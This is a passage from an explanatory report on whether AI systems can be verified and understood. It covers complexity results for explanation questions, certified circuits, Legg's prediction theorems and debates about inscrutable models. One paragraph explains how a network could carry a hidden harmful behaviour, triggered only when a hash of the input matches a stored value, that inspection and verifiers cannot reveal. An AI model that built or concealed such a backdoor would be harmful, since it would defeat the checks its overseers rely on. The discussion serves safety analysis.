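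The maximum size has not grown in the past year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same image network, with 138 million weights, as the largest. Its inclusion shows only that someone posed questions about it. Those questions cover changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 numbers in the image. Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks of the same size. One test set uses image transformers reduced to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model.

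A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. Many of the competition's questions are about whether small changes to one input can change the network's answer. Checking this is useful for a collision-avoidance system, but nobody can yet express "never gives dangerous advice" as a set of inequalities.

Verifiers can be wrong too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. A proof could therefore fail to hold for the real network when an output is extremely close to the limit.

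### Comparing kinds of model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed using complexity classes to compare how interpretable models are. By their definition, one type of model is more computationally interpretable than another for a given question if answering it for the first type falls in a strictly lower class. They found that decision trees and linear models were more interpretable than neural networks on most of the questions they studied. Using a finer classification, they also proved that some questions are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

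*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees. The paper considered five questions about a single decision. Four are the versions of the loan question, and the fifth is how important a given fact is, as measured by the popular Shapley value. Revealing the applicant's facts one at a time can change the model's expected output at each step. A fact's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders.

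| Question about a decision | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee it? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Could changing at most d facts reverse it? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do some d or fewer facts guarantee it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
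| How many settings of the other facts preserve it? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is this fact's Shapley value? | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

"#P-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in #P. The entries for ensembles allow any number of models. Answering questions about these ensembles is about as hard as answering them about neural networks, even if the ensembles combine many tiny models.

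Reducing the number of models affects the two kinds of ensemble very differently. Two linear models are enough to make the first two questions intractable. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target 17, the answer is yes, because 3 + 14 = 17. One linear model can test whether the total of the chosen numbers is at least 17, and another whether it is at most 17. If the ensemble outputs 1 only when both models do, finding an input with output 1 means solving subset-sum, which is NP-complete. The third question reaches its full Σ₂ᴾ difficulty with five linear models, and the last two questions are already hard for one.

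This result depends on weights with many digits. If the weights were small whole numbers such as 1, 2 and 3, a program could quickly answer the first question by listing every pair of totals that two linear models can reach. The proof therefore doesn't imply that such models are hard to analyse.

Four of the five questions are tractable when an ensemble has few trees. The exception is the third, which is NP-complete even for one tree. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf, which gives that tree's vote. A program can examine the whole ensemble by listing every combination of one leaf from each tree, discarding those that require contradictory facts, and adding up the votes in each of the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is easy for a computer, but 100 such trees have 10^200. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees over many shallow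 ones.

A program can quickly merge several neural networks and their voting rule into one larger network, so questions about an ensemble are in the same complexity class as questions about a single network, which are already hard to answer.

Computational interpretability differs from being understandable to people. Three of the five questions are in P for linear models, yet nobody could understand a linear model with a million weights by reading it. Someone might also find two short formulas clear even though pairs of linear models are intractable in general. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. Its strength is that results apply to every method of analysis. Whether people should use simpler models in practice also depends on accuracy and on what readers can follow, which a later section discusses.

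### Models that add up separate parts

An additive model gives each input its own function and adds up the results. A loan model might score age and income separately, so nobody has to consider how they interact. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that it can be hard to compute answers about even these models, depending on what values the inputs can take.

If each input has a short, fixed list of possible values, the first three questions in the table are in P, whatever functions the model uses. A program can try every value of each input separately and find the most damaging one. If inputs can be any real number, the questions are still in P when the functions are smooth curves made of simple polynomials. The questions become intractable when each function is a neural network, because finding the highest point of even one such function is a hard verification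 problem.

The difficulty also depends on the type of output. If the model outputs the total and each input has a short list of values, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time, because an input's Shapley value is its own contribution minus the average of that contribution. If the model outputs only "approve" or "refuse", depending on whether the total passes a threshold, computing Shapley values is #P-complete. The effect of one input then depends on how close the others bring the total to the threshold.

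By contrast, checking whether an input ever matters can be easier with continuous inputs than with discrete ones. When the functions are smooth, the total from the other inputs takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so knowing those two numbers is enough. With discrete inputs, the total may skip some values, and checking whether it ever falls in a particular range resembles the subset-sum problem. The check is in P for smooth functions of continuous inputs but coNP-complete when each input has a short list of possible values. Complexity therefore depends on the question and the inputs as well as the type of model.

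### Finding circuits with guarantees

The questions so far concern a model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internals, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified the computational complexity of many versions of circuit search in multilayer perceptrons. Many of these are intractable, and some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

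The 3-SAT networks help show why. Suppose a network outputs 1 when its input satisfies a formula and 0 otherwise. If the formula has no solution, a circuit with no parts, which always outputs 0, matches the network on every input. Confirming this match means proving that the formula has no solution, which is a coNP-complete problem.

In practice, researchers compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead proved that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every small change to the chosen images. They joined the network to a copy of its circuit so that both received the same input, set the parts outside the circuit to fixed values, and used α,β-CROWN for the proof. Their procedure removes one part at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still works.

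They compared this with the usual sampling method on four sets of images. All the circuits from the new method stayed close to the network throughout the permitted changes, compared with only 9.5% to 46.5% of those from sampling. The new method's circuits were only slightly larger. For one set of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image), compared with 16.5 for sampling. But the proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, while sampling took less than a second.

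Finding the smallest circuit remains difficult. Suppose one part of a circuit gives the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller one that works, so a procedure that removes one part at a time can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if adding parts never makes a valid circuit invalid, and they found conditions that guarantee this property. Even then, a completely different circuit might be smaller. Their method for finding the smallest one includes an NP-complete problem, which existing solvers can often solve quickly.

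Certified circuits therefore only partly answer the hardness results. They exist for small image networks, and each proof covers only inputs near particular images. The method is also limited to networks that verifiers can handle. Like the compact proofs described earlier, it requires extra computation to provide certainty.

### Programs that can run for ever

A model can be hard to analyse without having millions of weights. The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. A program that repeats this until it reaches 1 is about two lines long. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 along the way.

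The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Lothar Collatz raised the question in the 1930s, and the conjecture remained unproved for more than eighty years, although computers confirmed it for every starting number up to 2^68. A simple question about a system's behaviour can therefore be extremely hard to answer even when the system has a complete and very short description. The difficulty comes from repetition, since nobody knows in advance how many steps a number will need.

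Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known is whether a program will eventually stop on a given input, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. If an algorithm could answer this question, someone could write a program that applied the algorithm to the program's own code and then did the opposite of the prediction. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. In 1972 John Conway proved that a general version of the Collatz problem, which allows any rule from a large family of similar ones, is also undecidable.

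Undecidability means that no single method works for every program, but it implies very little about any particular program. We can easily tell, for example, that a program that counts down from ten will stop. Conway's theorem doesn't settle whether the original Collatz rule always leads to 1, or whether people can prove it. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which. Whether a particular true statement has a proof is a question of incompleteness, which the next section discusses again alongside Shane Legg's theorem about prediction.

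The verification questions above are decidable for an ordinary ReLU network. The network performs a fixed number of operations for each input and has a finite number of on/off patterns, so a computer with enough time could answer any of them. Undecidability can return when a network is part of a larger system that runs without limit, such as a language model that writes and runs its own programs, because questions about that system include questions about the programs. A time limit makes these questions decidable again, though not necessarily tractable.

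### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these hardness results concern the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete even if only some of its instances are hard. The proofs construct instances in which the network encodes a logical formula, which nobody trains an image network to do. Nearly all the networks people use may be much easier to analyse than the worst ones.

A model's structure can greatly affect how hard it is to answer questions about it. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows that deciding whether a system can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete when a compact logical circuit describes the system. He then answers a question of this kind for a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but the classifier is a decision tree, so he only has to compare its leaves.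 Deleting a set of blocks is unsafe if two inputs that differ only in those blocks reach leaves with different answers. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every answer on 510 test images, but the classifier needs 15 to do so for all possible inputs.

Solvers are also improving, which doesn't contradict the theorems. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete and slow. They speed up α,β-CROWN by discarding input regions that can't contain a violation. Kaulen and colleagues include the team's report that this more than halved the running time on networks used to certify that a control system is stable.

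The competition's success rate of 94% is still a poor guide to networks in general, because the participants proposed and voted on the questions, and the largest language models are far bigger than the networks tested. Hard cases also turn up without anyone designing them. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each, even though the six image networks involved had been trained to make proofs easier. For one pair of these networks, making the layers wider raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of unsettled questions from 6.6% to 14.3%.

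Complexity classes describe how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size, so they give no direct estimate of how long a particular question will take to answer. A method whose running time grows with the square of the number of weights counts as tractable because it is polynomial, yet it would need about 10^24 operations for a network with a trillion weights. A method that takes exponential time may still be practical for a network with ten units.

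The worst case matters most if someone has deliberately hidden something in a model. A cryptographic hash function turns any message into a short code, and is designed to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A ReLU network can compute the same function, so someone could build a network that behaves normally unless the code of its input matches a stored value, in which case it does something harmful. Anyone inspecting the weights could even find the harmful part, but neither they nor a better verifier could find an input that triggers it without breaking the hash function. We can't determine from complexity theory whether ordinary training ever produces behaviour this hard to find.

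## Whether a capable system has to be complex

If large networks are hard to analyse, one remedy would be to build smaller, simpler systems. But some people argue that no system with broad abilities could be simple. One argument is based on how much there is to know about the world, and another on theorems about what short programs can learn.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument from knowledge in 2025, using the fact that tyres are usually black. Its premises are:

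1. A system with human-level abilities needs a vast number of facts like this one, along with their exceptions. There are many types of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones change colour when they get muddy.
2. Either programmers write these facts into the code or the system learns them.
3. If programmers write them, the code becomes so long that nobody can follow it.
4. If the system learns them, the code may be short and clear, but the learned part is enormous. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already fits this description, with 175 billion weights and a fairly simple training program.

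Part of any capable system will therefore be inscrutable, whatever its design. Making the learned part a million times smaller than GPT-3 wouldn't work, because it would then contain only 175,000 numbers, fewer than nine for each of the about 20,000 words an average adult knows.

Turing (1950) considered both programming an intelligent machine by hand and teaching it. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, could produce that many in about fifty years. He preferred to program a "child machine" and teach it, and he expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

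The later history of AI supports his preference for learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built human knowledge into their programs, but methods that relied on more computing power eventually outperformed them. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods for acquiring them. His examples are good evidence that these methods outperform hand-written knowledge, but weaker evidence that the better methods must be inscrutable. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which Sutton describes as simpler than the rival approaches.

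### Large but readable

The weakest step in the dilemma is the inference that an enormous system must be inscrutable. Turing noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds about two billion binary digits, twice his limit for the talking machine. At eight digits per character, that is roughly 40 million words, which would take more than a year to read full-time. But anyone can look up tyres in a few minutes, because the articles are in alphabetical order and most sentences make sense without the rest of the book. A single weight in a neural network usually means nothing by itself, and there is no index of the weights that matter for tyres.

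A learner might store its knowledge in a more orderly way. Its designers could fix a format for concepts and the rules for using them, so they would know what the system does with each entry even if it had a billion entries. Byrnes replies that a known format doesn't supply labels. In a causal graph, for example, people know that arrows run from causes to effects. But if the graph has 175 billion arrows and no names, reading that one numbered node affects another with a strength of 0.034 is little help. People can read an encyclopaedia because its authors used words that readers already knew, but someone would have to work out what a learner's entries stand for, and some might match no human word.

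How readable a system is also depends on what the reader wants to know. Finding one fact in an encyclopaedia is quick, but checking that no two articles contradict each other means comparing all of them. Many safety questions are of the second type, because answering them means checking the whole system for anything harmful.

Some guarantees about a system hold regardless of what its learned part contains. If a network's last operation replaces every output above 1 with 1, the network never outputs more than 1, whatever its weights. Programmers often get guarantees in a similar way, by using only kinds of code that are certain to finish running. Designers can therefore prove some properties of a system even if its learned part is enormous, as long as they know in advance which properties they want.

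The dilemma also applies only to knowledge. A system could have a huge, unreadable part that predicts what will happen and a small, readable part that chooses actions. Language models use one set of weights for both. Even in a divided system, a goal such as "keep people healthy" would have to refer to people as the predicting part represents them, so someone would still have to read some of that part.

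### The learning rule and what it learns

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, distinguish a network's learning rule from the weights it ends up with. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, which students on deep learning courses learn to understand. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the millions of weights that training produces.

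Lillicrap and Kording argue that how simple a capable system can be depends on how far the strategy for its task can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written instructional books on Go for centuries without finding a short set of rules for playing it really well. However many rules a Go player has, the ones still missing matter a good deal.

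Everyday knowledge resembles Go in this respect. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. No general principle implies these facts, so a learner has to pick up each one from the world. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object. Lillicrap and Kording are certain only that people know more than a few bytes about each, but think it may be megabytes. The total could therefore range from a few hundred kilobytes to tens of gigabytes.

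Lillicrap and Kording's argument limits how far simple laws could describe networks in bulk, as they describe a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to birth, and Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks store what they learn much as brains do. A law for the average course of training could still exist, as work on central flows suggests, but it wouldn't contain what a network learns about balloons.

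Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of understanding a trained network, and suggest that someone might find an intermediate language for describing what networks do. To pass their demanding test, the language would have to let people write a good image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. Researchers could now do something like this for modular addition by writing the sum of cosines by hand. But arithmetic is simple, and the argument about balloons doesn't apply to it.

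### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is an exact measure of how far x can be compressed. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and stops. For an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, it is the length of the shortest program that keeps printing the sequence forever.

A string of 32 characters that repeats "ab" has low complexity, because a short program can print "ab" sixteen times. A string of 32 random characters usually has no description shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter programs, so at least one string of every length is incompressible. Most strings are nearly incompressible, since fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the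 other.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to test strings in order until it found one with K above a billion bits, and then print that string. This is a contradiction, because no program under a billion bits can print such a string.

Upper limits are easier to find, because an object's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it. The training code, training data and random starting values together reproduce a trained network exactly, so its complexity is at most their combined length. For an image recogniser, most of that length comes from the photographs. A network that learns Go only by playing against itself needs just the rules of the game as data, so its complexity is at most the length of a fairly short program, even if it has tens of millions of weights.

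Low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make a system understandable. A short program can produce the Go network's weights by repeating the whole of training, but this doesn't explain any of the network's moves, and nobody can read its strategy. When Lillicrap and Kording describe Go as hard to compress, they mean that nobody has found a short method for judging a position without a long calculation. This property differs from Kolmogorov complexity and is closer to what people want when they ask for an explanation.

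### A sequence that defeats any predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used Kolmogorov complexity to ask whether a short program could be a very general learner. He deliberately made the conditions generous to the learner. A sequence is any endless list of 0s and 1s that some program can print. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and always returns a prediction of the next one, with as much time and memory as it needs. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one.

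Every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong. Each symbol in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the symbols before it. For example, one predictor picks whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by predicting 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is more common, so it predicts 1 and the next symbol is 0. That restores the tie, and the pattern repeats. The sequence is 101010…, which is very simple, yet this predictor gets every symbol wrong.

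A program that prints the opposite sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for running it and reversing its answers. If p is the predictor, ω the opposite sequence and c the length of the extra instructions, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. Combining the two facts gives

K(p) > n − c.

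A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n. Random predictions don't help, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always print the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than chance.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument earlier, against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a logic of induction (Sterkenburg, 2018, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*). According to Sterkenburg (2026, *Solomonoff Induction*), a generalised form of the argument also defeats the attempt to get a universal predictor from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that a later section explains.

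Legg's limit is almost exact, because he also described a predictor of about the minimum length. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print endless sequences. The predictor stores h. It runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each printed one more symbol than the predictor has seen, then copies the next symbol from one that matches the data so far. Eventually only the h endless programs get that far, and any that print a different sequence stop matching. Storing h takes about n bits, and almost all the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

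Those n bits record how many programs run for ever in a useful way, which is a form of the halting problem. They contain no facts about tyres or anything else the sequences might describe. Legg's theorem and Byrnes's dilemma therefore lead to the same conclusion, that a capable system is complex, for unrelated reasons.

The size of n matters too, because a thousand bits is only 125 characters of text. A 100-line program might contain 30,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a program of that length that can learn every sequence of complexity up to almost 30,000 bits.

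Legg's own examples show that a simple predictor can learn a complex sequence, though people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that the predictor must be equally complex. A program that always predicts 0 can learn any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), describes a short predictor that learns any sequence that eventually repeats, even if the repeating block is a million random bits.

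But some individual sequences do require a long predictor. To construct one, Legg combined all predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever member has made the fewest mistakes. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what this combined predictor predicts, so the member being followed is wrong at every step. No member can stop making mistakes, because it would eventually have the fewest, be followed, and be wrong again. So no predictor shorter than n bits can learn the sequence, which itself has a complexity of about n.

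### Powers that no proof can establish

Legg's second theorem limits what can be proved about such predictors. It applies to any formal system of axioms and rules that can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and that proves no false ones. For each such system there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system can't prove the statement for any predictor, although it is true of infinitely many.

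The proof uses a hypothetical program that lists every possible proof in the system, searching for one that ends in such a statement for a fixed n. If it finds one, it prints the predictor p named in it. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe the formal system, plus a few to write down n. Writing n = 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits, or somewhat more with a marker for where the number ends. If the search succeeds, this short program produces p, so K(p) is small. But p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so K(p) must be at least about n. When n is large enough, these can't both be true, so the search must run forever without finding a proof.

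Gregory Chaitin had used the same kind of search to prove a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In Chaitin's version, each formal system has a complexity limit, and the system can't prove that any particular string exceeds it, even though almost all long strings do. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, so his theorem concerns predictors short enough to fit on one page.

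He argued from these theorems that very general predictors must be complex and that, beyond a certain point, their development must become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extended both conclusions to systems that learn to earn rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards, and thought this limited the mathematical study of intelligence in general.

### Why the theorems leave most sequences alone

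One of Legg's own lemmas greatly narrows these conclusions. It describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can produce the nth symbol within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. These sequences can be arbitrarily complex even though the predictor's length is fixed.

After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs that have reproduced all n symbols and printed at least one more. It then picks the shortest of these, breaking ties by a fixed order, and predicts the next symbol in that program's output. If no program qualifies, it predicts 1.

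To see why this works, let q be a program that prints the sequence fast enough. Once n is at least the length of q, the predictor includes q in its search, and from the starting point on, q always finishes in time. Only finitely many programs come before q in the order. Any of these that prints a wrong symbol fails the comparison permanently once the true symbol appears, and any that stops printing will eventually have printed too few symbols. Once all such programs have been ruled out, the program the predictor selects is always right.

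This predictor can learn to predict even a sequence with a complexity of a trillion bits if some program prints it quickly enough. It fails only on sequences for which every program exceeds 2^n steps infinitely often. According to the thesis, any growing computable function, including 2^(2^n), could replace 2^n. So when predictors have unlimited time, the first theorem requires them to be long only because of sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Photographs, text and other natural data are almost certainly not among these sequences, since no known physical process could carry out 2^n steps as n grows.

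This predictor is useless in practice because after 50 symbols it would have to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 160,000 years. This long running time is also why the predictor doesn't contradict the first theorem. Its opposite sequence exists, but the obvious way to compute it is to run the predictor, which takes far more than 2^n steps.

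The limit applies again, in a more relevant form, if predictors must also be fast. A sequence whose every symbol is the opposite of what a fast predictor predicts is also fast to compute, because each symbol takes one run of the predictor and one reversal. So no fast predictor, however complex, can learn every sequence that takes about as long to compute as its own predictions. To learn all of those that a fast program of up to n bits can print, it must itself be about n bits long. Legg notes that his argument also holds for measures of complexity that include time.

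However, the sequences in this version are still built by copying a predictor and reversing its answers. An opponent in a guessing game who had a copy of the predictor could produce one, but nothing suggests that photographs of cats form such sequences. A learner can fail on sequences built this way and still be good at everything people want from it.

Legg's theorems therefore give little support to the claim that intelligence defies mathematical analysis. They rule out proofs of one extremely strong property, the ability to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. They don't rule out generalisation bounds, theories of training, or proofs about learning all sequences within a time limit, such as his lemma. Legg suggested limiting both the sequences and the predictors and asking how quickly a predictor learns, though he warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

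The short predictor in the lemma also shows that a simple learning rule can produce complex results. A person can understand the entire rule in a few minutes, but the program it selects for a particular sequence may be millions of bits long and impossible to follow, and understanding the rule doesn't make the program easier to read.

### Why an elegant learner might end up looking like noise

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) argues that people could probably write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He describes the essay as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. He notes that the code for training a transformer isn't very complicated but the trained model is, and he also cites Legg's first theorem.

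He applies the theorem to trained language models, which can pick up new patterns from the text they are given. The learner is then the trained model, including all its weights, and it is highly complex. But the theorem would explain this complexity only if the model could learn every sequence up to some high complexity, which nobody has shown. The model is more likely to be complex because of what it knows about the world.

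Another of his reasons comes from data compression. A file with a visible pattern can still be shortened, so a file that cannot be shortened has no visible pattern and looks random. If understanding consists of compressing observations, a perfect learner's memory would look like noise from outside.

That conclusion is right about appearances, but a compressed copy of an encyclopaedia also looks like noise, and the right program can turn it back into readable articles. Real networks are also far from perfectly compressed. Qiu and colleagues described trained language models in about one bit per weight, much less than the space weights normally take up. These networks are hard to read even though they contain a lot of redundancy, so something other than near-perfect compression must be the cause.

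Wyeth also doubts that a short starting program would make a system safer. Developers know exactly what a language model is trained to do, which is to predict text accurately, but he thinks this doesn't fully describe what the finished model pursues. He suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem. One commenter on the essay agrees that understanding a system doesn't make it safe, but replies that a well-understood design can at least block particular failures. Wyeth does expect a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, because people could choose more wisely what a system optimises.

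### Programs that can always be faster

Wyeth's final reason is the speedup theorem, which Manuel Blum proved in 1967. It shows that some problems have no fastest program. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem such that, for any program that solves it in t steps, another solves it in fewer than about log₂ t steps on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first takes a million steps, the second takes about 20. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end.

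Wyeth concludes from this that improvement needn't lead to a best method. He expects methods to get more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible, and the programs in Blum's sequence do grow longer as they get faster.

The details of the theorem make it a poor model of progress in AI. A commenter under Wyeth's essay explains that the problem involves simulating a long list of programs, and that the first ones take by far the most time. A faster solution stores the results for those programs in a table instead of simulating them. Some entries record that a program never stops, which may be true but impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. The faster solutions therefore exist, but no general procedure can find them all.

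Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids the speedup theorem by considering only programs that someone could prove correct. He describes one short algorithm that runs three processes at once:

- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
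- Another, also with 10%, calculates what those time limits are for the input in question.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up, and stops when one finishes.

If p is any program with such proofs and t(x) is its time limit on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5·t(x) + d·(time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

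steps, where c and d depend on p but not on x. Suppose there is an undiscovered way to multiply large tables of numbers much faster than any known method, with a proof that it works. Hutter's algorithm would already be nearly as fast on large enough tables, although nobody knows the method. He also proved that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it, apart from a fixed amount of extra time. On this measure, speed doesn't require complexity.

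The fixed amounts are enormous, however. The constant c grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, so a 1,000-bit proof would add more than 10^300 steps. In practice, people avoid that delay by finding a good program once and keeping it, which makes the stored code longer but each later use faster. Similarly, developers train a neural network by running a long calculation once and storing the results in its weights. Hutter's guarantee requires a formal specification of the problem, so it doesn't extend to recognising cats or holding a conversation.

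## Whether logic, probability or code would be easier to understand

A system with broad abilities has to store a great deal of knowledge, but not necessarily as the weights of a neural network. Logical rules, probability models and ordinary computer code can hold knowledge too, and small examples of all three are easy to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He is known for complaining that today's systems are "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the weights of each layer form one.

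The complaint implies that developers made an avoidable choice and that another kind of system would be easier to understand. Steven Byrnes, who set out the dilemma about tyres, thinks Yudkowsky believes this but isn't certain. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that none of the obstacles he lists is impossible to overcome in principle. He thinks people could probably build a safe superhuman AI in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work reliably. He compares the present with the decades when most networks used the sigmoid, a more complicated and fragile function than the ReLU that later replaced it. The comparison gives a reason to hope for better methods but doesn't identify any, so much of the dispute has been about the older alternatives.

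### What the labels contribute

John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that causal diagrams, a common example of a readable model, only look readable. He uses an example in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models. The season affects the chance of rain and the chance that a garden sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

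Such a model allows exact calculations. Suppose that in spring it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler independently runs on 40%, and that the pavement is wet whenever at least one happens. It is then wet on 58% of days, because 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.3/0.58, or about 52%. If someone then learns that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. People reason in much the same way, which makes the model seem easy to understand.

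None of this arithmetic uses the words "rain" and "sprinkler". If the nodes were called B, C and D, the chance of B given D would still be 52%, and it would still fall to 30% given C as well. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe his sleep. The season would affect the room temperature and how much he exercises, both would affect how well he sleeps, and that would affect how productive he is the next day. Without the labels, a reader has to work out what each node stands for by comparing its behaviour with the world. Researchers who study a unit in a neural network face the same task.

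A label can also be wrong. A node called "tree" might respond to anything tall and green, and someone relying on the name could miss the mistake. Wentworth therefore sees some advantage in the success of deep learning, because nobody thinks they know what an unlabelled unit means.

One commenter replies that neural networks are readable too if a person chooses the meaning of every unit in advance. The two-unit network at the start of this report is an example. By this account, whether a person wrote the model or a computer learned it matters more than whether it consists of weights or probabilities. This seems right and is compatible with Wentworth's main point.

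Another commenter defends causal models for a different reason. If researchers discovered that a language model applies a standard method of probabilistic reasoning to an enormous causal graph, that would be a major advance even if nobody could read the graph. Someone who builds a causal model directly knows from the start that it works this way and does no other kind of computation. A respondent accepts part of this argument but notes that causal graphs and neural networks are both circuits that limit which parts can affect which others.

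### Models with fewer parts

Byrnes agrees with Wentworth's main point but thinks the title goes too far, because the number of parts matters as well. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled numbers to solve with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how the data might have arisen. The program is clearly easier to understand. If the problem instead takes a quadrillion numbers with deep learning and a trillion with the program, the program is still 1,000 times smaller, but nobody can understand either.

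The answer therefore depends on how fast M grows as a system becomes more capable. In the same discussion, a researcher in probabilistic programming is optimistic about systems that learn programs resembling the ones people write. The designers choose meaningful building blocks, so the learned programs inherit some of that meaning. This has worked for a program that learns handwritten characters. Byrnes accepts the example but doubts that the approach would scale to a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Such a model would have to cover tyres, etiquette and mathematicians' tricks, and it is unclear how anyone could automatically name a physicist's intuitions in English.

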